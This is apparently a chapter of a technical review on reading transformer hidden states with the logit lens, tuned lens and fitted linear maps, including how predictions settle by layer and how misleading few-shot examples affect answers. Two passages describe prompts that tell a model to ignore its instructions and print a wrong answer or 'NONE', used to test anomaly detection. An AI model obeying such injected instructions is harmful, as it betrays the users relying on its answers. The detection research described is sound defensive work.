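A participant in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* found a likely source of trouble in the 125-million-parameter version, which is that its input vectors all contain nearly the same large component. Their average length is 11.4, and their mean has length 11. Applying the unembedding to them produces the same token whatever the input, whereas applying it to GPT-2's input vectors almost always produces the correct token. If the component stays in the hidden states until the last layer removes it, that would explain why keeping that layer helps. Nobody in the discussion tested this explanation, but subtracting the mean made the input vectors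 look normal, reducing their average cosine similarity from 0.93 to 0.002.

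## GPT-Neo, BLOOM and Pythia: where direct reading fails and a fitted linear map helps

GPT-2 was a favorable case for the logit lens. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to other models in 2023, it often returned nonsense or repeated the input. They attributed much of this to systematic differences between the middle layers and the last one, which a small fitted map can correct. The map greatly improves predictions from earlier layers, but raises the question of whether a prediction was already in the hidden state or came from the map.

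### How direct reading fails

The logit lens failed before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is about two thirds of the model's 32 layers. It failed differently on BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, and on Meta's OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, the top prediction was often the input token, which is nearly always wrong for a model that predicts the next word. Kao and colleagues had seen the same thing in BERT, where the visible word was the right answer to an easy task.

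Logit lens predictions that look sensible can still be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over all positions in a large body of text, once for the logit lens and once for the final layer. They measured the lens's bias as the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens about a sixteenth of the probability the final layer gives them, on a geometric average weighted by the final layer's average probabilities. For comparison, the bias between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the 75 times larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits, a difference of about half a percent.

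With a bias this large, it's misleading to describe the successive readings as a belief that the model revises as evidence comes in, because anyone who knew the bias could predict which tokens would gain probability in later layers without looking at the text. But low bias alone doesn't make a lens useful, since a lens that ignored the text and always gave each token its average frequency would have no bias.

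### Why the middle layers look different

The logit lens leaves out the remaining layers' updates, which is reasonable only if those updates average about zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector everywhere, as in the easy case of the toy example, the logit lens misses that vector every time. GPT-Neo's input vectors share a large component, which may cause the same problem if later layers remove it.

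Another cause is outlier dimensions, a few coordinates of the hidden state that vary far more than the rest. They are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two that dominate the statistics of the hidden states from then on. Outliers can disrupt the logit lens because the normalisation step divides the whole vector by its typical size. For example, if a vector has 4,095 numbers of size 1 and one of size 640, its root mean square is about 10, so normalisation shrinks the 4,095 smaller numbers tenfold. The unembedding then receives a vector very different from those it received in training.

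After removing the two outliers, Belrose and colleagues compared layers by their covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices, and there was often a sharp change at the last layer. The researchers call this representational drift. As with the shifting directions that Ashkboos and colleagues found, this doesn't prove that the directions for particular words have moved. It would be stronger evidence if correcting for drift improved the predictions, which the tuned lens tests.

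### Building the tuned lens

The first step is to replace the missing updates with a constant vector b(l), fitted separately for each layer l:

softmax(W · norm(h(l) + b(l)))

This corrects for updates that are the same everywhere. It can't correct for drift, because adding a constant doesn't rotate or stretch anything. The second step therefore adds a matrix A(l):

tuned lens(h(l)) = softmax(W · norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

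The matrix can rotate the hidden state, scale down an outlier, or mix coordinates. For the previous section's imaginary model, whose middle states had turned by 180 degrees, the right matrix would multiply by −1. The unembedding W and the normalisation still come unchanged from the model.

Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimise the average KL divergence from the final layer's distribution to the lens's. A(l) starts as the identity matrix, so the lens is initially close to the logit lens and departs from it only where this reduces the loss. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 2^18 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of lenses for a model took less than an hour on eight A40 graphics cards.

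They found that training a new unembedding for each layer, instead of A(l), took considerably more training and often ended with worse perplexity. An unembedding has one row for every token in the vocabulary, from about 50,000 in GPT-2 to more than 250,000 in BLOOM, while A(l) has only one row for each dimension of the hidden state. Salfati later trained new unembeddings for Mistral 7B, but only briefly, so the results may understate what Mistral's middle layers contain.

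### What the fitted map improves

The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the model families tested, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. It also had far less bias. Its perplexity fell layer by layer toward the final value, and its curves differed less between separately trained models than the logit lens's did.

For GPT-Neo, the tuned lens applied the model's last layer after the fitted map, so its predictions from early layers include some of the model's own later computation. For BLOOM 560M, Belrose and colleagues tested the lenses with and without the last layer, and the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than direct reading in both cases.

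In Pythia 12B, a lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest drop in performance. The drop grew as the layers' covariance matrices became less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and the drop was −0.78). This supports the drift explanation because it links the statistical change between layers to how well a lens works. The drop was larger when a lens trained on layers with the outlier dimensions was used on layers without them than the other way round.

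A lens can still work after the language model is trained further. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA and another on Vicuna, then used both to read Vicuna. On general text, the LLaMA lens diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than the Vicuna lens did. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Fine-tuning had evidently changed very little about how the middle layers represent information.

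"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested whether the readings could be used to detect attacks on Pythia 12B. The model was given multiple-choice questions, some followed by a message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. A standard outlier detector, fitted only to normal prompts, used the probability of each answer at every layer to detect the attacks. On the yes-or-no questions of the BoolQ dataset, it separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly with the tuned lens (a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance) but scored only 0.61 with the logit lens. On the science questions of SciQ, it scored 0.64 with the tuned lens and 0.70 with the logit lens. A detector that used a middle layer's hidden states without turning them into predictions scored 1.00 on BoolQ and 0.75 on SciQ.

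### The linear shortcut

At about the same time, Yom Din and colleagues found a cheaper way to fit a map. They ran sentences through a model, recorded the hidden state at one random position in each, and used linear regression to predict the last hidden state from an earlier one. The regression finds the matrix A that minimises

Σ ‖A · h(l) − h(L)‖²

where the sum runs over the recorded positions. The model's output step then turns A · h(l) into a prediction. The tuned lens minimises the error in the predicted probabilities, while the linear shortcut minimises the error in the hidden state and never looks at the probabilities. It also has no constant vector. Its advantage is cost, since it needs no gradual training and used only 9,000 positions, about 7,000 times fewer than the tuned lens.

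This map beat direct reading in GPT-2 by more than 20 percentage points up to layer 44. In the early layers, its top guess matched the final layer's 28% to 45% of the time. That guess was among the final layer's five most probable tokens 52% to 74% of the time and among the top ten 62% to 82% of the time. Many of the misses were therefore tokens that also had a high probability in the full model's output.

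The gains in BERT were even larger. In the first ten layers of the 24-layer version, the unmodified output layer had scored close to zero. The shortcut scored between 8% and 52% there, depending on the layer and on whether the final layer's top 1, 5 or 10 tokens counted as a match. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in ____", the shortcut replaced "fellowship" and "cyclist" with "time" and "2009", which at least fit the gap. In the manual check of 50 sentences, the share of grammatically plausible guesses rose from 52.8% to 85.4%.

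The maps also worked on a different kind of text. When Yom Din and colleagues swapped maps fitted on Wikipedia with maps fitted on news articles, BERT's top-1 agreement hardly changed and GPT-2's fell by between 5.5% and 8% of its original value. The maps must therefore capture something about how the layers relate that is not specific to one type of text.

A map applied to a single hidden state cannot supply the information that attention in later layers would bring in from other positions. Yom Din and colleagues examined how much this matters in the 24-layer GPT-2. In every layer after a given one, they replaced attention with a linear map applied only to the current position, but kept the feed-forward networks. From about layer 7, the resulting predictions agreed with the full model's more often than those made by skipping the remaining layers altogether. Replacing attention also did less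 harm than replacing the feed-forward networks. They speculate that GPT-2 has often finished gathering context in its early layers. If so, much of what is lost by skipping the later layers is processing at the same position, which a linear map can only approximate.

The shortcut also did better in the early-exit test described for BERT. The table gives the average number of layers the program could skip at 95% agreement with the final layer.

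| Model | Direct reading | Linear shortcut | Additional saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 1.4 layers (5.9%) | 3.3 layers (13.8%) | 7.9 points |
| BERT, 24 layers | 3.5 layers (14.6%) | 4.8 layers (20.0%) | 5.4 points |

The savings are small compared with the agreement in early layers, because the program needs a way to identify which early predictions are reliable. They also exclude the computation needed for checking. In this GPT-2, the unembedding has about 51 million entries and a layer has about 13 million weights, so computing a full set of probabilities after a layer takes more arithmetic than running the layer. A program that checked after every layer would lose more time than it saved.

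### Does the map find a prediction or make one?

The source of a correct early prediction matters for claims about what the model has computed by a given layer, though not for saving computation. Suppose a hidden state represents "the capital of France" and a later layer would convert this to "Paris". If a linear map can make the same conversion, a lens trained to match the final output will learn it and show "Paris" before the model has computed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this as a limitation of the tuned lens and cites evidence from 2026 that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

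Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, argue that the logit lens is too weak to detect predictions present in early layers, while the tuned lens may be so strong that it produces predictions the model never made. Their evidence comes from applying a linear map to the input vectors before any layer has run. Any sensible prediction at that point must come from the map and the information already in the input vectors.

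They looked for bigram predictions, which are guesses at the next word based only on the current one. They had found small sets of weights, under 0.2% of the total in Pythia 1B, that reproduce bigram predictions when all the model's other layer weights are set to zero. They then fitted a linear map from the input vectors to the last hidden states of these reduced networks. To score the map, they calculated how surprising each actual next token was under the map's predictions and under true bigram frequencies, and correlated the two.

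| Model | Input vectors, no map | Input vectors, fitted map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.921 |

In two of the three models, a linear map alone produced good bigram predictions. However, Chang and Bergen fitted the map to networks they had selected for making bigram predictions, while a tuned lens learns from the full model's output. Their result therefore shows what a linear map can do with an input vector, but not how much of this a real tuned lens does.

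Balogh's measurements on the smallest GPT-2 are more direct evidence, because they include a tuned lens applied to the input vectors. Its accuracy there was only 3.5%, compared with 16.2% at layer 6, halfway through the model. Most of the accuracy at layer 6 in this model therefore depends on something the layers have added. The comparison doesn't show how much the lens itself contributes at layer 6, because the hidden state there is richer than the input vectors.

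Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens only on the model's own output because they had anticipated part of the objection. In their causal test, erasing directions that mattered to the lens also tended to change the model's output. Training on the model's output guards well against a lens that adds information the model lacks, but less well against one that computes the model's answer before the model does, because the training rewards matching the final output from earlier layers.

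Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of training in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 models sequences of 20,000 letters such as "F Q V F Q". A random process with fixed rules generated the letters, so the researchers could calculate the true probability of each next letter. At most layers, lenses trained on these probabilities predicted the next letter better than the models' own final output did. The researchers note that such a lens may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't use.

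They then trained ordinary tuned lenses, which are fitted only to the models' output. In early and middle layers, these lenses' predictions were also closer to the truth than the final output was. The lenses can't have learned this from the correct answers, so the result is much better evidence that the hidden states held a good prediction. Balcells and colleagues suggest that later layers pull the prediction back toward what is common in ordinary text. Smoothing is another possible explanation. If the final output contains errors that a linear map can't predict from the middle state, the lens will leave them out and may come closer to the truth by accident.

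Balogh also found that the tuned lens for GPT-2 gave the correct token in at least one layer for 47% of positions, while the model's last layer was correct for 39%. Some of the difference must be luck, because the lens makes 13 predictions for each token and the model makes one.

A fitted lens also has to give some answer when the hidden state contains little useful information, and predicting common tokens then minimises its loss. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the tuned lens's top guesses in early layers were mostly very common tokens, while the logit lens's were mostly rare ones. To check whether the lens's training had caused this, they retrained it for Pythia 6.9B with the token "the" weighted a thousand times less in the loss. "The" remained the second most frequent early guess. They concluded that the early hidden states themselves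 favour such tokens.

This is fairly good evidence, though the lens has no separate parameters for each token, so learning to predict similar words such as "a" could also raise the probability of "the". Gupta and colleagues also found that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does. This is weaker evidence, because training pushes the lens toward this match even if the hidden state contains nothing useful.

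### Newer models

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, applied a trained method they call a representation lens to eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used the tuned lens code and trained each map to match the final output for 500 steps, twice the original number, with 2^18 tokens per step. For the largest models, this took about four days on two graphics cards. Because the maps were trained, the high scores they report for early layers are not evidence that those layers can be read without fitting.

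The untrained logit lens did very badly on the same models. Lombardo and colleagues divide each model into three phases according to how the fitted maps change from layer to layer. In the first phase, which covers on average the first 20% of the layers, the logit lens's top prediction matched the model's final token about 1% of the time. The match rate was 3% to 10% in the middle phase, which covers 59% of the layers, and reached 30% to 50% only in the last fifth.

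The trained lens already did far better at layer 1. The paper gives the lens's top-1 agreement there as about 20% for two 32-billion-parameter models in one place and as 28% to 33% in another. Agreement rose to about 56% during the middle phase. Lombardo and colleagues infer that the information is present from the start but stored in overlapping directions that the unembedding can't separate. Bigrams could explain some of the layer 1 score more simply, since a linear map may be able to predict a common next word from the current word alone. Fitting the same lens to the models' input vectors would show how much of the 20% to 33% this accounts for.

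Lombardo and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that the map needs to correct only a small part of the hidden state. Maps limited to between 3% and 10% of the possible directions worked as well as full ones. This makes it less likely that the lens is rebuilding the later layers in detail, though a map limited to a few directions could still rely on a shortcut.

Models with more layers also had longer middle phases, while the first and last phases grew only slowly. Within these two families, the logit lens therefore works poorly on a larger share of the layers in deeper models.

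A fitted map doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) tested models that convert images into vectors and feed them to a language model alongside the text. It trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million of the positions holding image vectors and measured how many of the readings were interpretable. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one of four models and did worse in the other three. A tuned lens is trained to match the final layer's predictions, so it can help only where those predictions are useful. Developers usually train such models to predict text and don't score the output at image positions, which may be why the tuned lens helped so little.

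## Pythia and Llama: which words are settled at which depth

The required depth varies from word to word, which an average over all positions obscures. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to measure this variation in the 48-layer GPT2-XL and three 32-layer models (Pythia-6.9B and Meta's Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B). Words such as "the" often became the top prediction after a few layers, while nouns and verbs took more than half the layers. However, "the" is also a sensible guess without any information about the text.

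### Common tokens come first

Gupta and colleagues cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points and recorded each layer's most probable next token. They sorted the vocabulary into four groups by frequency. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text, the next 90 make up 16–20%, the next 900 another 16–21%, and the rest 35–40%.

In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. Tokens outside the thousand most common made up about 10% of the early guesses, and their share grew to three to four times that by the last layer. The other models showed a similar trend.

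Most early predictions changed by the final layer. The final layer's prediction differed from the first layer's about 80% of the time when the first layer predicted one of the ten most common tokens, and almost always when it predicted a token outside the hundred most common.

Still, the 20% of guesses that matched the final prediction are more than chance would explain. The ten tokens make up a third of the final predictions. If they were equally common there, guessing one of them without regard to the text would match 3.3% of the time. Always guessing "the" would probably do better, but "the" makes up only 4–5% of the text. The first layer's guesses therefore probably depend on the text to some degree, if only on the current word.

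### Does the lens favor common words?

The retraining test in the previous section suggests that the preference for common words comes from the model and not from the lens. The lens could have caused it, because KL divergence weights each token by its final probability, which gives common tokens the most influence on the lens's training. But "the" remained a frequent early guess even with its weight cut a thousandfold.

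Gupta and colleagues also argue that a bias from the training loss should appear at every layer, because each layer's map is trained on the same loss, yet common tokens dominate only the early layers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a lens would fall back on common words only where the hidden state offers nothing better, which happens mostly in early layers. The tuned lens can do this without using the hidden state. If the matrix A(l) were all zeros, the constant b(l) would produce the same distribution at every position, and training would push that distribution toward the model's average predictions. Training a lens on hidden states shuffled between positions would show how many of the early predictions come from this default.

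The logit lens has no fitted default, and its early guesses were mostly rare tokens. This is weak evidence that early layers favor rare words, because tokens outside the most common thousand make up 98% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so random guesses would nearly always be rare too. Gupta and colleagues give the same explanation.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) provide evidence that doesn't involve a fitted lens in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They split the output of each feed-forward network into a weighted sum of fixed vectors and used the model's own embedding matrix to see which tokens each vector promotes. In GPT-2, a small set of vectors promotes common words, and these vectors are found at all depths, not just in early layers. They are active mostly when the model has little context (three tokens or fewer) or when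 the next token is easy to infer, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

### Function words, content words and facts

Gupta and colleagues also sorted predictions by part of speech. They took the model's final prediction for each passage, such as "day" after "Today is a sunny", and found the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked that token first. They did the same for factual statements such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", keeping only those the model completed correctly. The table gives the approximate average layer.

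| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
| Fact consisting of one token | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer fact | 25 | 25 |

Predictions of prepositions and punctuation also settled early. At layer 10, the lens's top guess was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction for function words and punctuation as for content words.

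In Pythia, one-token factual answers became the top prediction at an earlier layer than the average content word, so recalling a fact doesn't necessarily take more depth than choosing an ordinary noun. Selecting only correct answers may contribute to this, and a factual statement also leaves fewer plausible continuations than most sentences.

### Why an early "the" is weak evidence

These figures group positions by the token that the model ends up predicting, so any token that the lens guesses often appears to be settled earlier than it is. Suppose the full model predicts "the" at 80 of 1,000 positions and a noun at 300, and the lens always returns "the", whatever the text. The lens would match every "the" at layer 1 and never match a noun, so determiners would appear to need far less depth than nouns, even though 920 of the lens's 1,000 guesses disagree with the model.

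Pythia's first layer seems to do better than this reader, but the current word alone could explain the improvement. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) applied the logit lens to GPT-2 on a sentence about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. GPT-2 correctly predicted "in" after "figure" and "of" after "field" from an early layer onward. The logit lens uses no fitted map, so it can't have supplied these words, but each commonly follows the word before it.

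Content words can come just as early when the current word strongly predicts them. Balogh found that the smallest GPT-2 had "Lincoln" as its top prediction after "Abraham" at the first layer. In a prompt about the speed of light, the correct word "second" became the top prediction only at the last layer. Over all positions, the tuned lens first gave the correct next token at the input vector or the first layer in 9.7% of cases. The next four layers added 5.3 percentage points, and the last seven added 31.9. This would fit a model that makes some predictions early from the current word and others later because they need more context.

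An early match on "the" would be better evidence of understanding if the current word didn't suggest "the" and the layer also avoided "the" where only the wider context rules it out. Neither the average layer nor the match rate for determiners tests these conditions.

### Answers of several tokens

When Pythia gave a correct three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction near layer 27, the second near layer 20 and the third near layer 12. This is plausible for an answer like "New York City", because once "New York" is in the text, a layer can easily predict "City" without recalling where the Statue of Liberty is. The third token's early appearance therefore doesn't mean that the whole fact was available near layer 12.

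The averages also come from different numbers of questions (409 for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third), so some of the difference in depth may reflect which questions Pythia got right.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer takes more layers than a one-token answer because the model has to anticipate the rest. Word frequency could also explain the difference, since tokenizers tend to give common names a token of their own. The difference disappeared for incorrect answers, whose endings they marked using Google's Gemini 2.5. Later tokens in those answers still became the top prediction at shallower layers than the first token did, so that finding is more robust.

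### Collecting the options, then choosing

On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the models seemed to work in two phases. Gupta and colleagues gave them four solved examples followed by a new question, on tasks such as MMLU (exam questions with options A to D) and labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and their order changed in the second half.

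In Pythia, the leading option on MMLU kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the film reviews, "positive" ranked higher on average until the last layer. So a middle layer would usually answer in the right format, which it could take from the four examples, but its choice of answer would be much less reliable.

Gupta and colleagues tested the boundary between the phases without a lens by using activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another input. They ran a film review through the model and saved the hidden state at the position just before the answer. They then inserted that state at the same layer while the model processed an MMLU question, and let the remaining layers run normally.

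If they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, because the later layers could bring in the options from the MMLU prompt. If they did it at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the change occurred close to the layer where the tuned lens's top predictions first included only valid options, so the boundary seen with the lens affects what the model does.

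The method failed for Llama3-8B, where the lens placed the boundary too late because words that weren't options, such as "neutral", stayed among its top predictions. In all four models, the test shows only when the hidden state fixes the set of possible answers. Swapping states between two MMLU questions with different answers would better test when the model chooses between A and B.

### When the top token stops changing

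A token that ranks first at one layer can lose that rank at a later one. Geva and colleagues use the term saturation for the point after which the top token no longer changes. If the top guesses at six successive layers are "the", "a", "city", "the", "the" and "the", then "the" first comes top at layer 1 but saturates at layer 4. Stopping would have been safe only from layer 4 onward, which cannot be known until all the layers have run.

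Gupta and colleagues based their averages on the first time a token becomes the top prediction. They found similar patterns when they used the last time instead, so brief early appearances don't explain the difference between word types. But this doesn't rule out the possibility that early layers guess "the" by default and later layers happen to leave that guess unchanged.

Geva and colleagues examined 2,000 examples in a 24-layer GPT-2 and found 1,579 in which a feed-forward update caused saturation. Usually, a few vectors strongly pushed up the winning token. Tokens that lost first place received almost no push in either direction on average, which suggests that other tokens overtook them.

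In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to lower ranks. Using the logit lens on GPT2-XL, they found that the top five tokens tended to settle in order of rank, starting with the top token. They avoided the tuned lens because a map trained to match the final output could hide changes among the lower-ranked tokens. They propose that the model carries out a series of separate tasks, one for each rank.

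But they found the same order, up to the fourth token, in a GPT2-XL with random weights. A simpler explanation could cover both models. Among many random scores, the largest tend to be the furthest apart. With 50,000 draws from a normal distribution, the average gap between the top two is about twice the gap between the second and third. If the updates become small compared with the hidden state, the top-ranked token will stop changing before the lower-ranked ones do. Saturation alone is therefore not evidence that a model has worked out its answer.

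In the trained model, early settling had some connection with being right. When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, its second choice was correct 32% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the output, compared with 17% if it had settled only in the last layer.

### Whether later layers do new work

If many predictions settle early, the remaining layers might contribute little. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers computed and the final probabilities.

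Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed. It also barely affected predictions at later positions in the text, except for a few layers near the top. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as earlier ones for the prediction at the current position. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token and doesn't produce intermediate results for further use.

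The layers that Csordás and colleagues describe as refining a prediction may still change the answer, replacing a plausible prediction with the model's final one. In Pythia and Llama3-8B, content words first became the top prediction near layer 20 of 32, and the choice between multiple-choice options also took place in the second half of the layers.

They also found that the logit lens's predictions began to approach the final ones at about the depth where the effect on later positions faded. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports a similar change around the middle of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, with very little progress toward a prediction before that point. This is weaker evidence than the skipping experiment because the tuned lens finds some of Pythia's predictions much earlier, so part of the change must come from the hidden states taking a form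 that the unembedding can decode.

The division into halves isn't universal either. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, the early layers made little use of each other's results from earlier positions, and the model began to combine those results only around layer 40.

### Harder words and harder problems

Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use their later layers more on difficult problems, as they expected. They calculated an average layer number, weighted by how much each layer affected later predictions. It didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They used only 20 examples for each level.

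Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found much the same in Qwen2.5 models. One of their measures was the first layer at which the logit lens's top five tokens overlapped with the model's final top five by more than 30%. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, counting from 0, this was layer 61 for everyday reasoning, 59 for school mathematics and 60 for competition mathematics, so the logit lens gave poor predictions until very late on all three.

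*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested a single answer token and reached a partly different conclusion. The models read short family stories and completed sentences such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", where the right word followed from a chain of 2 to 10 relationships. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

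Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed this effect because they averaged over all the tokens in an answer. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has an example of how that could happen, in which the logit lens is applied to an answer that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote to a science question. Predictions for words such as "and" and "is" often came close to their final distributions at fairly shallow layers, while those for the result "13" and the text after plus and equals signs needed many more layers. The prediction for "13" settled earlier once the number had already appeared in the answer. A long solution to a hard problem contains many easy words and repeated results, so its average depth can be close to that of a solution to an easy problem even if the decisive tokens need more layers.

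## Question answering: middle layers that match or beat the last one

Most of the tests so far scored middle layers by how often they agreed with the last layer, so a middle layer could never score higher than the last one. Questions with known answers allow a fairer comparison because every layer can be scored against the correct answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found that middle layers regularly beat the last one when the prompt contains false information. With ordinary prompts, a middle layer can often match the last one but rarely beats it by much.

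### False examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples of a task, followed by the question for the model to answer. Halawi and colleagues built such prompts from 14 text classification datasets, whose tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The example answers in each prompt were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, with "negative" after every positive review and "positive" after every negative one. In tasks with more than two labels, each class got the label of another class.

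The researchers tested 11 models: GPT2-XL, EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned versions of these three, four sizes of Pythia, and Llama2-7B. The prompts contained up to 40 examples, or up to 20 for GPT2-XL. They read every layer with the logit lens.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true examples as with false ones. The two accuracies separated at what the paper calls a critical layer, after which accuracy tended to keep rising with true examples and to fall with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Pythia 6.9B it came at layer 9, and in Llama2-7B between layers 13 and 17.

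With false examples, stopping partway gave more correct answers than running the whole model. Llama2-7B did better at layer 19 than at its last layer on all 14 datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of three models with and without their later layers.

| Model | Layers kept | False examples, full model | False examples, cut off | True examples, full model | True examples, cut off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
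| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain with false examples is clearly larger than the noise. Even in GPT-J, stopping early recovers only a little over a third of the accuracy lost to the false examples. The paper's cut-offs range from layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B to layer 36 in GPT2-XL, and a user would need questions with known answers to find the best one.

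These accuracies are calibrated, which makes middle layers look more usable than they are. Suppose a layer gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 after every positive review and 0.7 after every negative one. Its answer is always "positive", so it is right half the time. Calibration compares each probability with the dataset's median, here 0.75, so the layer scores 100%. This measures well whether a layer distinguishes the two kinds of review, but a program using the layer's answers would first have to collect many reviews and know roughly how many were positive. Without calibration, GPT-J's early layers fell to chance on some datasets, though stopping early still often beat the full model.

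### Heads that copy the wrong answer

Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which look at the earlier text separately. Halawi and colleagues suspected that some heads in the later layers find examples similar to the question and copy their labels. They searched for these heads with a score:

score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

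For a task with three labels, a head that puts 60% of its attention on the labels of same-class examples and 20% on the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that attends equally to all the labels scores zero if the classes are balanced.

The researchers calculated the scores on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. They then disabled GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, and tested the model on the 14 real datasets. The accuracy gap between true and false examples shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with true examples fell by 1.3 points. Disabling five random heads did little. The selected heads also had the expected effect on the toy task, where they raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one. For random heads, the average difference was −0.04.

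Larger cuts to GPT-J gave similar results. Disabling all attention after layer 16 raised its accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.6%, almost as much as removing those layers. Disabling only the feed-forward networks raised it to just 38.0%. But in GPT-NeoX, disabling the late attention slightly lowered accuracy, from 45.2% to 44.4%, so the explanation doesn't apply in the same form to every model.

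Copying heads are only part of the mechanism. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified two more groups of heads that help process false examples. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes the same sequence in Pythia and Llama models, where middle layers build the correct answer and upper layers override it. It also reports that when the examples carried a variety of nonsense labels, the models still moved probability toward the set of labels they had seen. Copying can't explain this effect, because there was no single wrong label to copy.

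### Why the advantage depends on the prompt

Halawi and colleagues scored answers against the true labels, but the examples in the prompt support the false ones. After 40 reviews with swapped labels, a swapped label is the most likely continuation of the text. The last layer therefore gives the prediction that training rewards, and the middle layer scores higher because the examples have not yet fully affected its prediction. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the specific label that the false examples suggested twice as often with 40 examples as with none, so it had picked up the pattern and had not just become less accurate.

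When the examples are true, the same late processing helps or makes little difference. Removing GPT-J's later layers gains 10.3 points with false examples and loses 1.5 with true ones. If these averages held elsewhere, stopping early would help overall only if more than about 13% of prompts had entirely false examples. The paper mentions a net benefit from removing GPT2-XL's late layers even with true examples, but its averages fall slightly, from 54.2% to 53.7%.

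The advantage also depends on what the label words mean. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" and swapped the letters, no layer beat chance. A middle layer can connect a glowing review with "positive" using what the model learned in training, but it can get the meaning of "A" only from the examples. The wording of the prompt matters too. Of 15 phrasings of the film review task, ten showed accuracy rising and then falling with false examples, and four did not. The other gave poor results even with true examples.

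The effect extends to other misleading prompts. Middle layers did better when the example labels were random or half of them were wrong. In a preliminary test on eight tasks, GPT-NeoX did better at layer 20 than at its last layer when the prompt contained an instruction to ignore the task and output "NONE".

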